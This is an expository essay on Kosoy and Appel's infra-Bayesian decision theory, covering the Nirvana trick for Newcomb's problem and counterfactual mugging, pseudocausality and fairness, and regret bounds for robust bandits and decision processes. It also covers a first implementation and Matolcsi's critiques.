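Ordinary learners can still go wrong if they experiment at random. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell and colleagues studied agents that estimate the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such an agent can only settle on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent has that policy. Suppose Omega knows how likely the agent is to take one box but can't foresee its random choices. An agent that nearly always takes one box nearly always finds it full. When it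 occasionally takes both, it usually gets $1,001,000, so it learns that taking both earns more. It therefore can't settle on taking one box, even though that policy earns the most.

### The Nirvana trick

In Kosoy's solution, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about Omega's prediction, so its hypothesis is a set containing one environment for each prediction Omega might have made. In each environment, the agent gets infinite utility if it ever acts contrary to the prediction. Kosoy and Appel call this outcome Nirvana.

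| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is therefore worth min($1,000,000, ∞) = $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth min(∞, $1,000) = $1,000. Murphy never chooses a wrong prediction, because a wrong prediction would give the agent the best possible outcome, so the agent compares only the cases in which Omega is right.

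No observation will contradict this hypothesis, because Omega's predictions are never wrong. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a technical post in the 2020 sequence, also requires every hypothesis to give Murphy some way to avoid Nirvana, whatever the agent's policy, so the agent doesn't spend its time trying to reach Nirvana.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that would pay gets an expected $499,950 if Omega predicted that it would. If Omega predicted a refusal, the coin still lands heads half the time, and the agent then pays and makes the prediction false, so the expected utility is infinite. An agent that would refuse gets 0 if Omega predicted the refusal and infinite expected utility otherwise. The worst case is $499,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

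For Newcomb's problem, the trick amounts to evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. A reader of a later introduction to the theory thought this was true in general, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging. An evidential agent who sees heads stops caring about tails and refuses to pay, while the infra-Bayesian agent still counts the money it would have won on tails.

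Appel and Kosoy warn that the infinite version of the trick works only with deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a private coin to choose between one box and two would have some chance of contradicting any prediction, and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. They therefore treat the coin as part of the environment, where Omega may be able to read it. They also considered making Nirvana a reward of 1 in every later round. This version is mathematically cleaner but covers fewer problems, because Murphy may accept a small chance of the agent getting a finite reward in return for a prediction that hurts the agent.

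### Impossible, not infinitely good

Kosoy says she first introduced infinite utility as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then found that they could replace it with an empty set. Here, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions over what happens next for each state and action. If that set is empty, nothing can happen next, so the hypothesis rules out taking that action in that state. The agent values a set by the lowest expected utility among its members. By convention, this minimum is infinite for an empty set, because removing members from a set can never lower its minimum, so the set with no members must have the highest value.

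Filan found this more natural than infinite utility, and it partly answers the objection that the trick is a hack. Infinity is now the value the worst-case rule gives for a contradiction, rather than a wonderful reward that Omega's mistakes would produce. In a later review of the introduction, a co-author wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from the mathematics.

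A commenter on the introduction asked whether the trick would break under any rule other than the worst case. A coauthor replied that an agent that assumed the best case would need the opposite trick, in which a wrong prediction sends it to hell. This also fits the empty-set explanation, since the maximum of an empty set counts as minus infinity. But a rule that averages over the set's members gives no value when the set is empty.

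Another critic on LessWrong objected that someone has to put the infinite utility in by hand, so the trick assumes the result it is meant to produce. The objection still partly holds, because although an empty set is a better way to write "Omega is never wrong", the agent's prior must still include that hypothesis. Including it seems fair for Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that Omega is never wrong, but doesn't answer the causal theorist's question of why Omega's accuracy should matter to someone choosing after Omega has filled the boxes.

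### What the agent can learn

Kosoy asks what an agent would come to believe if it played the same game repeatedly, rather than starting from a diagram of what causes what. In the interview, she claims that the agent's payoff converges to the UDT payoff, which is the most any policy could expect at the outset given that Omega predicts correctly. For this to hold, she says, the decision problem must be finite and repeated, the agent's prior must include the right hypothesis, and the problem must be pseudocausal, a condition that rules out one version of Newcomb's problem described below.

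The 2020 post proves a slightly different result, that an agent that already has the right hypothesis chooses exactly as UDT would, as long as changes to its policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. This condition allows an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It rules out an Omega that requires the agent to do so forever, because then a change of plan a million rounds away could empty today's box. The post then lists the problems this solves, but calls the list "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent knows which problem it faces.

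An agent's regret on a hypothesis is the gap between the highest value any policy can guarantee in the worst case and the value the agent's own policy guarantees. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if a single way of acting can bring regret to zero on all of them as the agent becomes more patient. The post proves that an agent will learn any learnable collection if it acts optimally under its prior over that collection.

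Kosoy later gave a simple sufficient condition for a collection of hypotheses to be learnable: the collection is finite, and time divides into episodes with nothing carried over from one to the next. Newcomb's problem replayed from scratch each round meets this condition. The interview's claim is therefore sound for simple repeated games, but having the right hypothesis in the prior is not enough to guarantee it. For instance, some other hypothesis might make it too dangerous for the agent to find out which one is true.

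### Transparent boxes

Filan raises a harder case, in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega fills the first box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box if it saw that the box was full. UDT recommends taking just the first box, because Omega then fills it and the agent gets $1,000,000.

An infra-Bayesian agent can't get this result from the Nirvana trick alone. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the first one full, it leaves that box empty, and the agent never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

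| Policy | Omega predicts one box on full, so the box is full | Omega predicts both on full, so the box is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always both | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always one | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both if full, one if empty | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. Yet against a predictor that is never wrong, the first would earn $1,000,000 and the second only $1,000.

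This problem violates a condition called pseudocausality. Suppose a certain distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and a second policy does the same thing in every situation that this distribution gives a positive probability. Pseudocausality says that the distribution must also be possible under the second policy. In this problem, an agent that always takes both boxes will find the first one empty and leave with $1,000. An agent that takes only the first box when it is full, and both when it is empty, does the same thing when the box is empty, so pseudocausality requires this outcome to be possible for it too. But an infallible Omega would never leave the box empty for such an agent.

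The trick still works if Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose Omega leaves the first box empty only if it predicts that the agent would then take both. An agent resolved to take only the first box, even when it is empty, can't find it empty, because its choice would then prove Omega wrong. This agent is willing to make a bad situation worse to prevent it. In the original version, the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, and a wrong prediction keeps the agent from ever reaching it.

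### Two repairs

One fix is to assign an infinitesimal probability to situations that never happen. Then, if Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent has an infinitesimal chance of seeing a full box and proving Omega wrong. Murphy avoids any chance of Nirvana, however small, so the wrong prediction is no longer an option. Kosoy says this complicates the mathematics a lot.

The other fix is to add noise, so that the first box is full 1% of the time whatever Omega predicts. An agent that would take only the first box when it is full then has a 1% chance of exposing a wrong prediction. This chance makes the expected utility of a wrong prediction infinite, so Murphy has to let Omega predict correctly, and the policy guarantees $1,000,000. Always taking both boxes guarantees only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

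The noise works because the reward for exposing Omega is infinite. A finite reward would have to exceed about $99.9 million to deter Murphy from the wrong prediction. If the box came out full by accident only one time in a million, the reward would have to exceed about a trillion dollars.

If the world isn't noisy enough, the agent can add noise by sometimes doing the opposite of what it intends. Filan didn't see how this would help, because once Omega has left the box empty, a random change in the agent's choice doesn't show what the agent would have done with a full box. Kosoy answered that the noise has to come before Omega decides whether to fill the box. In the agent's hypothesis, Omega first predicts what the agent intends, and then a biased coin determines whether the agent will do the opposite. Omega uses both the prediction and the coin to work out the agent's action, and decides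 whether to fill the box based on that action.

Suppose the agent intends to take only the first box if it is full, but Omega predicts that it intends to take both. When the coin reverses the action, Omega expects the agent to take only the first box, so it fills that box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take it alone, which contradicts Omega's prediction of its intention. The agent therefore goes to Nirvana, even though the coin changes its action to taking both boxes.

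Kosoy points out that learning algorithms usually need some random exploration anyway, which might justify adding noise. But she calls both repairs "a little hacky" and sees no deep philosophical justification for the second. Her doubt seems right, because exploration normally helps an agent find out what its actions do, whereas here the agent also has to believe that whether Omega fills the box depends on the coin.

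### Which problems are fair?

The alternative is to leave transparent Newcomb unsolved and call it unfair. Every decision theory needs some notion of fairness, since Omega could punish whoever follows that theory. Defenders of causal decision theory have used this point to excuse its losses in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy says Yudkowsky answered by calling a problem fair if the outcome depends on the agent's action and not on the algorithm that led to it, a test that Newcomb's problem passes.

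Pseudocausality allows the environment to punish an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done if a coin had landed differently, but not for what it would do in a situation of probability zero. Counterfactual mugging is fair by this standard, because heads had a probability of one half. Yudkowsky's condition, taken literally, excludes it, because on tails the prize depends on an action the agent never takes. If his condition also covers what the agent would do in other situations, it admits both counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb.

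Kosoy says pseudocausality may be a good enough fairness condition, but she isn't sure. One problem is that transparent Newcomb becomes fair if Omega has any chance of making a mistake, even one in a billion, although the agent could hardly notice the difference. This may not matter much in practice, since no real predictor is perfect. But it suggests that the line between fair and unfair depends more on how the Nirvana trick works than on any difference in what the agent deserves.

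### "All the paradoxes"

Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", then narrows this in the same answer to a very large class of them. Later, Filan asks whether the theory might handle other problems like Newcomb's badly, and she says she doesn't think so. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is an exception unless one accepts a repair. Another exception is the absent-minded driver problem, in which the driver can't remember whether they have already passed an exit. The 2020 post leaves this case open because its agents always know their own history. Kosoy also discusses a version of counterfactual mugging in which a computation replaces the coin, but her solution uses an extension of the theory in which the agent can run programs and learn from the results.

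Kosoy also says that nobody had given UDT a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. The 2020 result makes UDT precise for any problem whose description fully specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's policy. But it gives no method for working out, from a description of the physical world, which parts of that world depend on the policy.

Filan later made a related objection, that the theory seemed to be about the statistics of environments and not about how they work inside. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent does not treat its environment as a black box and learn by trial and error alone, which would take far more data. Filan conceded that "statistics" might be the wrong word, but thought the trouble with transparent Newcomb showed that the theory is about which actions do well across a range of possibilities, when it should be about what logically causes the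 agent's program to succeed. Kosoy saw some truth in this, but replied that an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn, and that it can't start out with a ready-made account of what logically depends on what.

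## The research programme and its results since 2021

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy lists many open problems. She and Appel want to prove regret bounds, which limit how much a learner can lose while it learns. They plan to start with bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options such as slot machines, and Markov decision processes, where the agent's actions also change the state of the world. She also wants to apply the theory to games, logic, embedded agency and learning about programs.

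### What the agenda hopes to prove

This work is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she set out in 2018 and updated in 2023. She hopes to describe an ideal AI system mathematically and prove that it will act acceptably in every situation, including ones nobody thought of. One could then draw conclusions about real systems that come close enough to the ideal. For example, it is very hard to predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero by studying its neural network. But AlphaZero plays roughly like minimax, an ideal method that searches every line of play, and one can prove that minimax never falls for scholar's mate, a four-move trap.

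*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) treats alignment as a learning problem. AI systems and their users share a universe but know only part of it and of each other's goals and behaviour. The AI systems have to learn enough to steer towards outcomes their users want.

Guarantees that assume realizability can fail when two learners play against each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Bob uses such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses describes her opponent. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural, general class that contains its own learners. Kosoy and Pathak consider it still open, despite some progress with reflective oracles.

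The usual way to drop realizability is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. In reinforcement learning, this usually takes an infeasible amount of data. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are a compromise. One of them still has to be true, but it can leave most of the world undescribed.

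David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory for three months with Kosoy as his mentor, doubted that we could learn much about real agents by studying an ideal one. He argued that Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, but a better theory of ideal decision-making would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expects the first transformative AI to be a similar jumble of heuristics. Kosoy hopes that researchers will either build AI on principles they understand or identify the ideal that deep learning approximates. The results since 2021 don't settle this, because they all concern idealised learners or very small problems.

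### Games, logic, programs and physicalism

Kosoy said in the interview that infra-Bayesian agents trivially do as well as possible in zero-sum games, because they already plan against an adversary. For other non-cooperative games, she expected to prove that they converge to rationalizable strategies, those a player could justify while assuming the other players are rational too. Two years later, Matolcsi found only very preliminary results about games between infra-Bayesian agents.

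The logic treats the overlap of two credal sets as "and", and the smallest convex set containing both as "or". It breaks the distributive law of ordinary logic. Let A say that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.5, B that it is 0, and C that it is 1. "B or C" allows every probability from 0 to 1, so "A and (B or C)" is just A, but "(A and B) or (A and C)" is a contradiction. Kosoy hoped that agents could write hypotheses in this logic and that it might be easier to compute with than classical logic, though she had proved nothing about that. The later regret bounds instead use hypotheses written as tables or linear equations.

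Turing reinforcement learning, the extension that lets an agent run programs, treats the computer as part of the agent's environment. In 2023 Kosoy still recommended it as a way for an agent to consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically.

The work on embedded agency became infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published later in 2021. A Solomonoff-style agent looks for short programs that reproduce its own observations. Such a program has to specify both the laws of physics and the agent's location in the universe, which makes it very long. A physicalist agent's hypotheses instead describe the universe from the outside, together with the agent's uncertainty about what various computations will output. Its utility depends on which computations the universe runs, so its values still make sense if it reads a chemistry textbook and replaces the people in its model with atoms.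 Kosoy also says a physicalist agent would take one box in a repeated version of transparent Newcomb, where the original theory needs a repair.

The main objection concerns the monotonicity principle, under which no computation can have negative value. An agent following this principle would create a hell full of tormented people in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy agrees that this is a serious problem. The best answer Matolcsi had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up space that could have held something better. He replied that the agent would still put humanity in labour camps if this let it colonise space slightly sooner. It might also build a torture chamber so that someone could enjoy rescuing a victim from it. Matolcsi considers the framework a failure for this reason. The finite-universe answer does seem too weak, because it treats suffering only as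 a waste of space and so gives the agent no reason to avoid suffering that is useful.

### The robust bandit

The regret bounds are about a game that Kosoy first called the imprecise bandit and later the robust bandit. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm. An adversary picks one hypothesis as the true one and doesn't reveal it. Then, in each of T rounds:

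1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The adversary can change its choice every round and react to what the learner has done. An arm's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for it. If V* is the highest such value among all the arms, then

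regret = T × V* − expected total reward

Suppose the true hypothesis says that arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, and arm B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. Then V* is 0.3, and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 300. If the adversary always sets B's probability to 0.9, a learner that sticks to A and gets a total reward of 300 has no regret, although B would have given about 900.

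The benchmark is higher if a more informative hypothesis is also true. For example, the adversary's behaviour also fits the hypothesis that B pays with a probability of at least 0.8. If the class includes that hypothesis, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must earn about 800. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such a learner always does at least about as well as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. They don't compare the learner with the best choice in hindsight because, in some robust decision processes, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

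With only a few arms, a learner can play whichever has the best average so far and try the others less and less often. Kosoy calls methods like this blind trial and error. She wants learners that exploit regularities, so that playing one arm reveals something about others. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2025), a journal version of her 2024 master's thesis, studies a large class of problems with infinitely many arms and linear structure. It proves that regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so a learner needs 100 times as many rounds to make its average regret per round ten times smaller. A later retrospective, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, describes this as the theory passing a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs too much data.

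### From bandits to decision processes

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper extends the game to episodic reinforcement learning by treating a complete policy for one episode as a single "arm". Their algorithm uses a simulated prediction market to make a forecast, then identifies the hypotheses it can't yet rule out. It chooses a policy that either does well under those hypotheses or helps to tell them apart. An ordinary hypothesis is kept if its predictions are close to the forecast. A credal set is kept if the forecast lies in or near it, even if the set also contains very different distributions, because the adversary may not have used them.

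For a problem with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best, which Tian and colleagues proved in a study of games between several agents, was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. Constants and logarithms aside, it is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 50 episodes, but with 100 states it is 500 million.

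This gives the result for Markov decision processes that Kosoy promised in the interview, at least for small tables of states. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and the bound covers only problems that restart after each episode. Like most of learning theory, the theory still doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

### An efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak's paper of October 2026 gives the first efficient algorithm for a robust bandit with this kind of structure. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a known linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For example, an equation might fix one coordinate of the average outcome and leave the others to the adversary.

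The first version of the algorithm keeps track of which combinations of arm and average outcome seem possible. These form an ellipsoid that starts out tiny. The learner scores each arm by the worst outcome the ellipsoid contains for it, then plays the highest-scoring arm for n rounds. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner tries that arm first. The scores tend to be too high because the learner hasn't yet seen everything the adversary can do. The learner then checks the average outcome of the n rounds. If it lies inside the ellipsoid, the arm has done about as well as its score indicated. If not, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

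Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so there can be only about log n of them. A block of rounds that ends in an enlargement can add about n to the regret. Every other block adds about √n because of random noise, and there are at most T/n such blocks. The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3). The improved version checks after every outcome and ends the block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about √T. For a million rounds, the regret is roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case in which regret of about √T is unavoidable.

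To pick an arm, the learner must find the best of infinitely many worst cases. Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a single maximisation problem with nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T.

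Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations can multiply the arm by the outcome. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even if one knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. They leave open whether their methods can make the 2025 algorithm for decision processes efficient.

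### The first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corners of its set of a-measures (scaled distributions with a constant added), since the worst case is always at a corner. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems, as expected.

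In another test, one arm paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. It had a better worst case than Bayesian agents certain of one particular pair of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

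The most informative experiment is the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm with the higher probability of reward also has some chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to each possibility. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

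| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior. It did no better than one with the right prior, but it didn't need to know how common risky worlds were. When the world is safe, it does worse than it could, because it works out which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids that arm in case it is the trap. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

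Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. This doesn't contradict the √T results, because Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for the actual world. If "safe or risky" counts as one robust-bandit hypothesis, its guaranteed value is only 0.3 per round, and the agent achieves that by playing the worse arm.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But the experimenters had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so in their words "there is nothing to be learned". The experiment therefore didn't test Kosoy's claim that an agent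 playing repeatedly will learn to do as well as updateless decision theory.

### What low regret does not guarantee

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi makes his most technical criticism, showing that an agent can have low regret on every hypothesis in its class and still behave stupidly in a world outside that class. Suppose the agent observes a bit each round and incurs a loss of 3 when the bit is 1. It also chooses between two actions, one with no loss and one that adds a loss of 1 and achieves nothing. Its policy is to take the action with the added loss as long as the bits alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and to switch permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks.

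If every hypothesis is an ordinary bandit, the alternating pattern almost certainly breaks soon, so the policy has low regret. But in a world where the bits really do alternate, the agent needlessly loses 1 every round. Using credal sets doesn't fix this. If Murphy controlled the bits completely, he could produce the pattern, and the agent would lose an average of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per round. But he could make it lose 3 per round by always showing a 1. The policy's worst case is therefore no worse than a sensible policy's, so the policy still has low regret.

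Credal sets do help in other cases, such as the sequence with a 1 in every position not divisible by a square number larger than 1 and a 0 everywhere else. No hypothesis with finitely many states predicts this sequence exactly, so a classical learner may fail on it. But an infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the others can be anything. If Murphy shows a 1 wherever the hypothesis allows, the agent loses 2 per round on average. If the agent makes a needless mistake whenever it sees the square-free sequence, Murphy can raise that loss to about 2.8 by showing that sequence. An agent with low regret on this hypothesis therefore can't behave that way. Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees were an improvement but still weak, and that it was unclear how detailed the hypotheses would need to be.

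Matolcsi also imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent assumes the worst about everything it can't explain, so when the sun comes out and it finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses accounts for so much good luck. Nothing in the theory then stops it from touching the stove again. Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore to learn, and that people who experimented with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished learning about the stove, and that the weather shouldn't change what it does.

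Kosoy conceded that a regret bound doesn't rule this out, but thought that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis implied that it should. She proposed a stronger condition to forbid it, that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when one adds a little noise to the true hypothesis. She then withdrew this, because two hypotheses can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it may have to keep touching it occasionally.

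Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a prior over hypotheses could be both rich and tractable, since simple deep learning algorithms already work well in many domains. The 2026 hardness results show that even simple-looking classes can be intractable, but they don't refute her assumption, because they concern the worst problems in a class rather than typical ones.

The later papers answer Matolcsi's complaint that the theory had produced few concrete theorems. They don't answer his objection about strange policies, because they measure regret in the same way and he had shown that low regret isn't enough to rule such policies out. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm is at least a natural one, and it changes arms only about log T times, so it wouldn't keep going back to the stove at random. But if the adversary is generous, the algorithm could still spend a long time on an arm with needlessly low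 reward without getting less than the guaranteed value, and this wouldn't count as a loss under their theorem.
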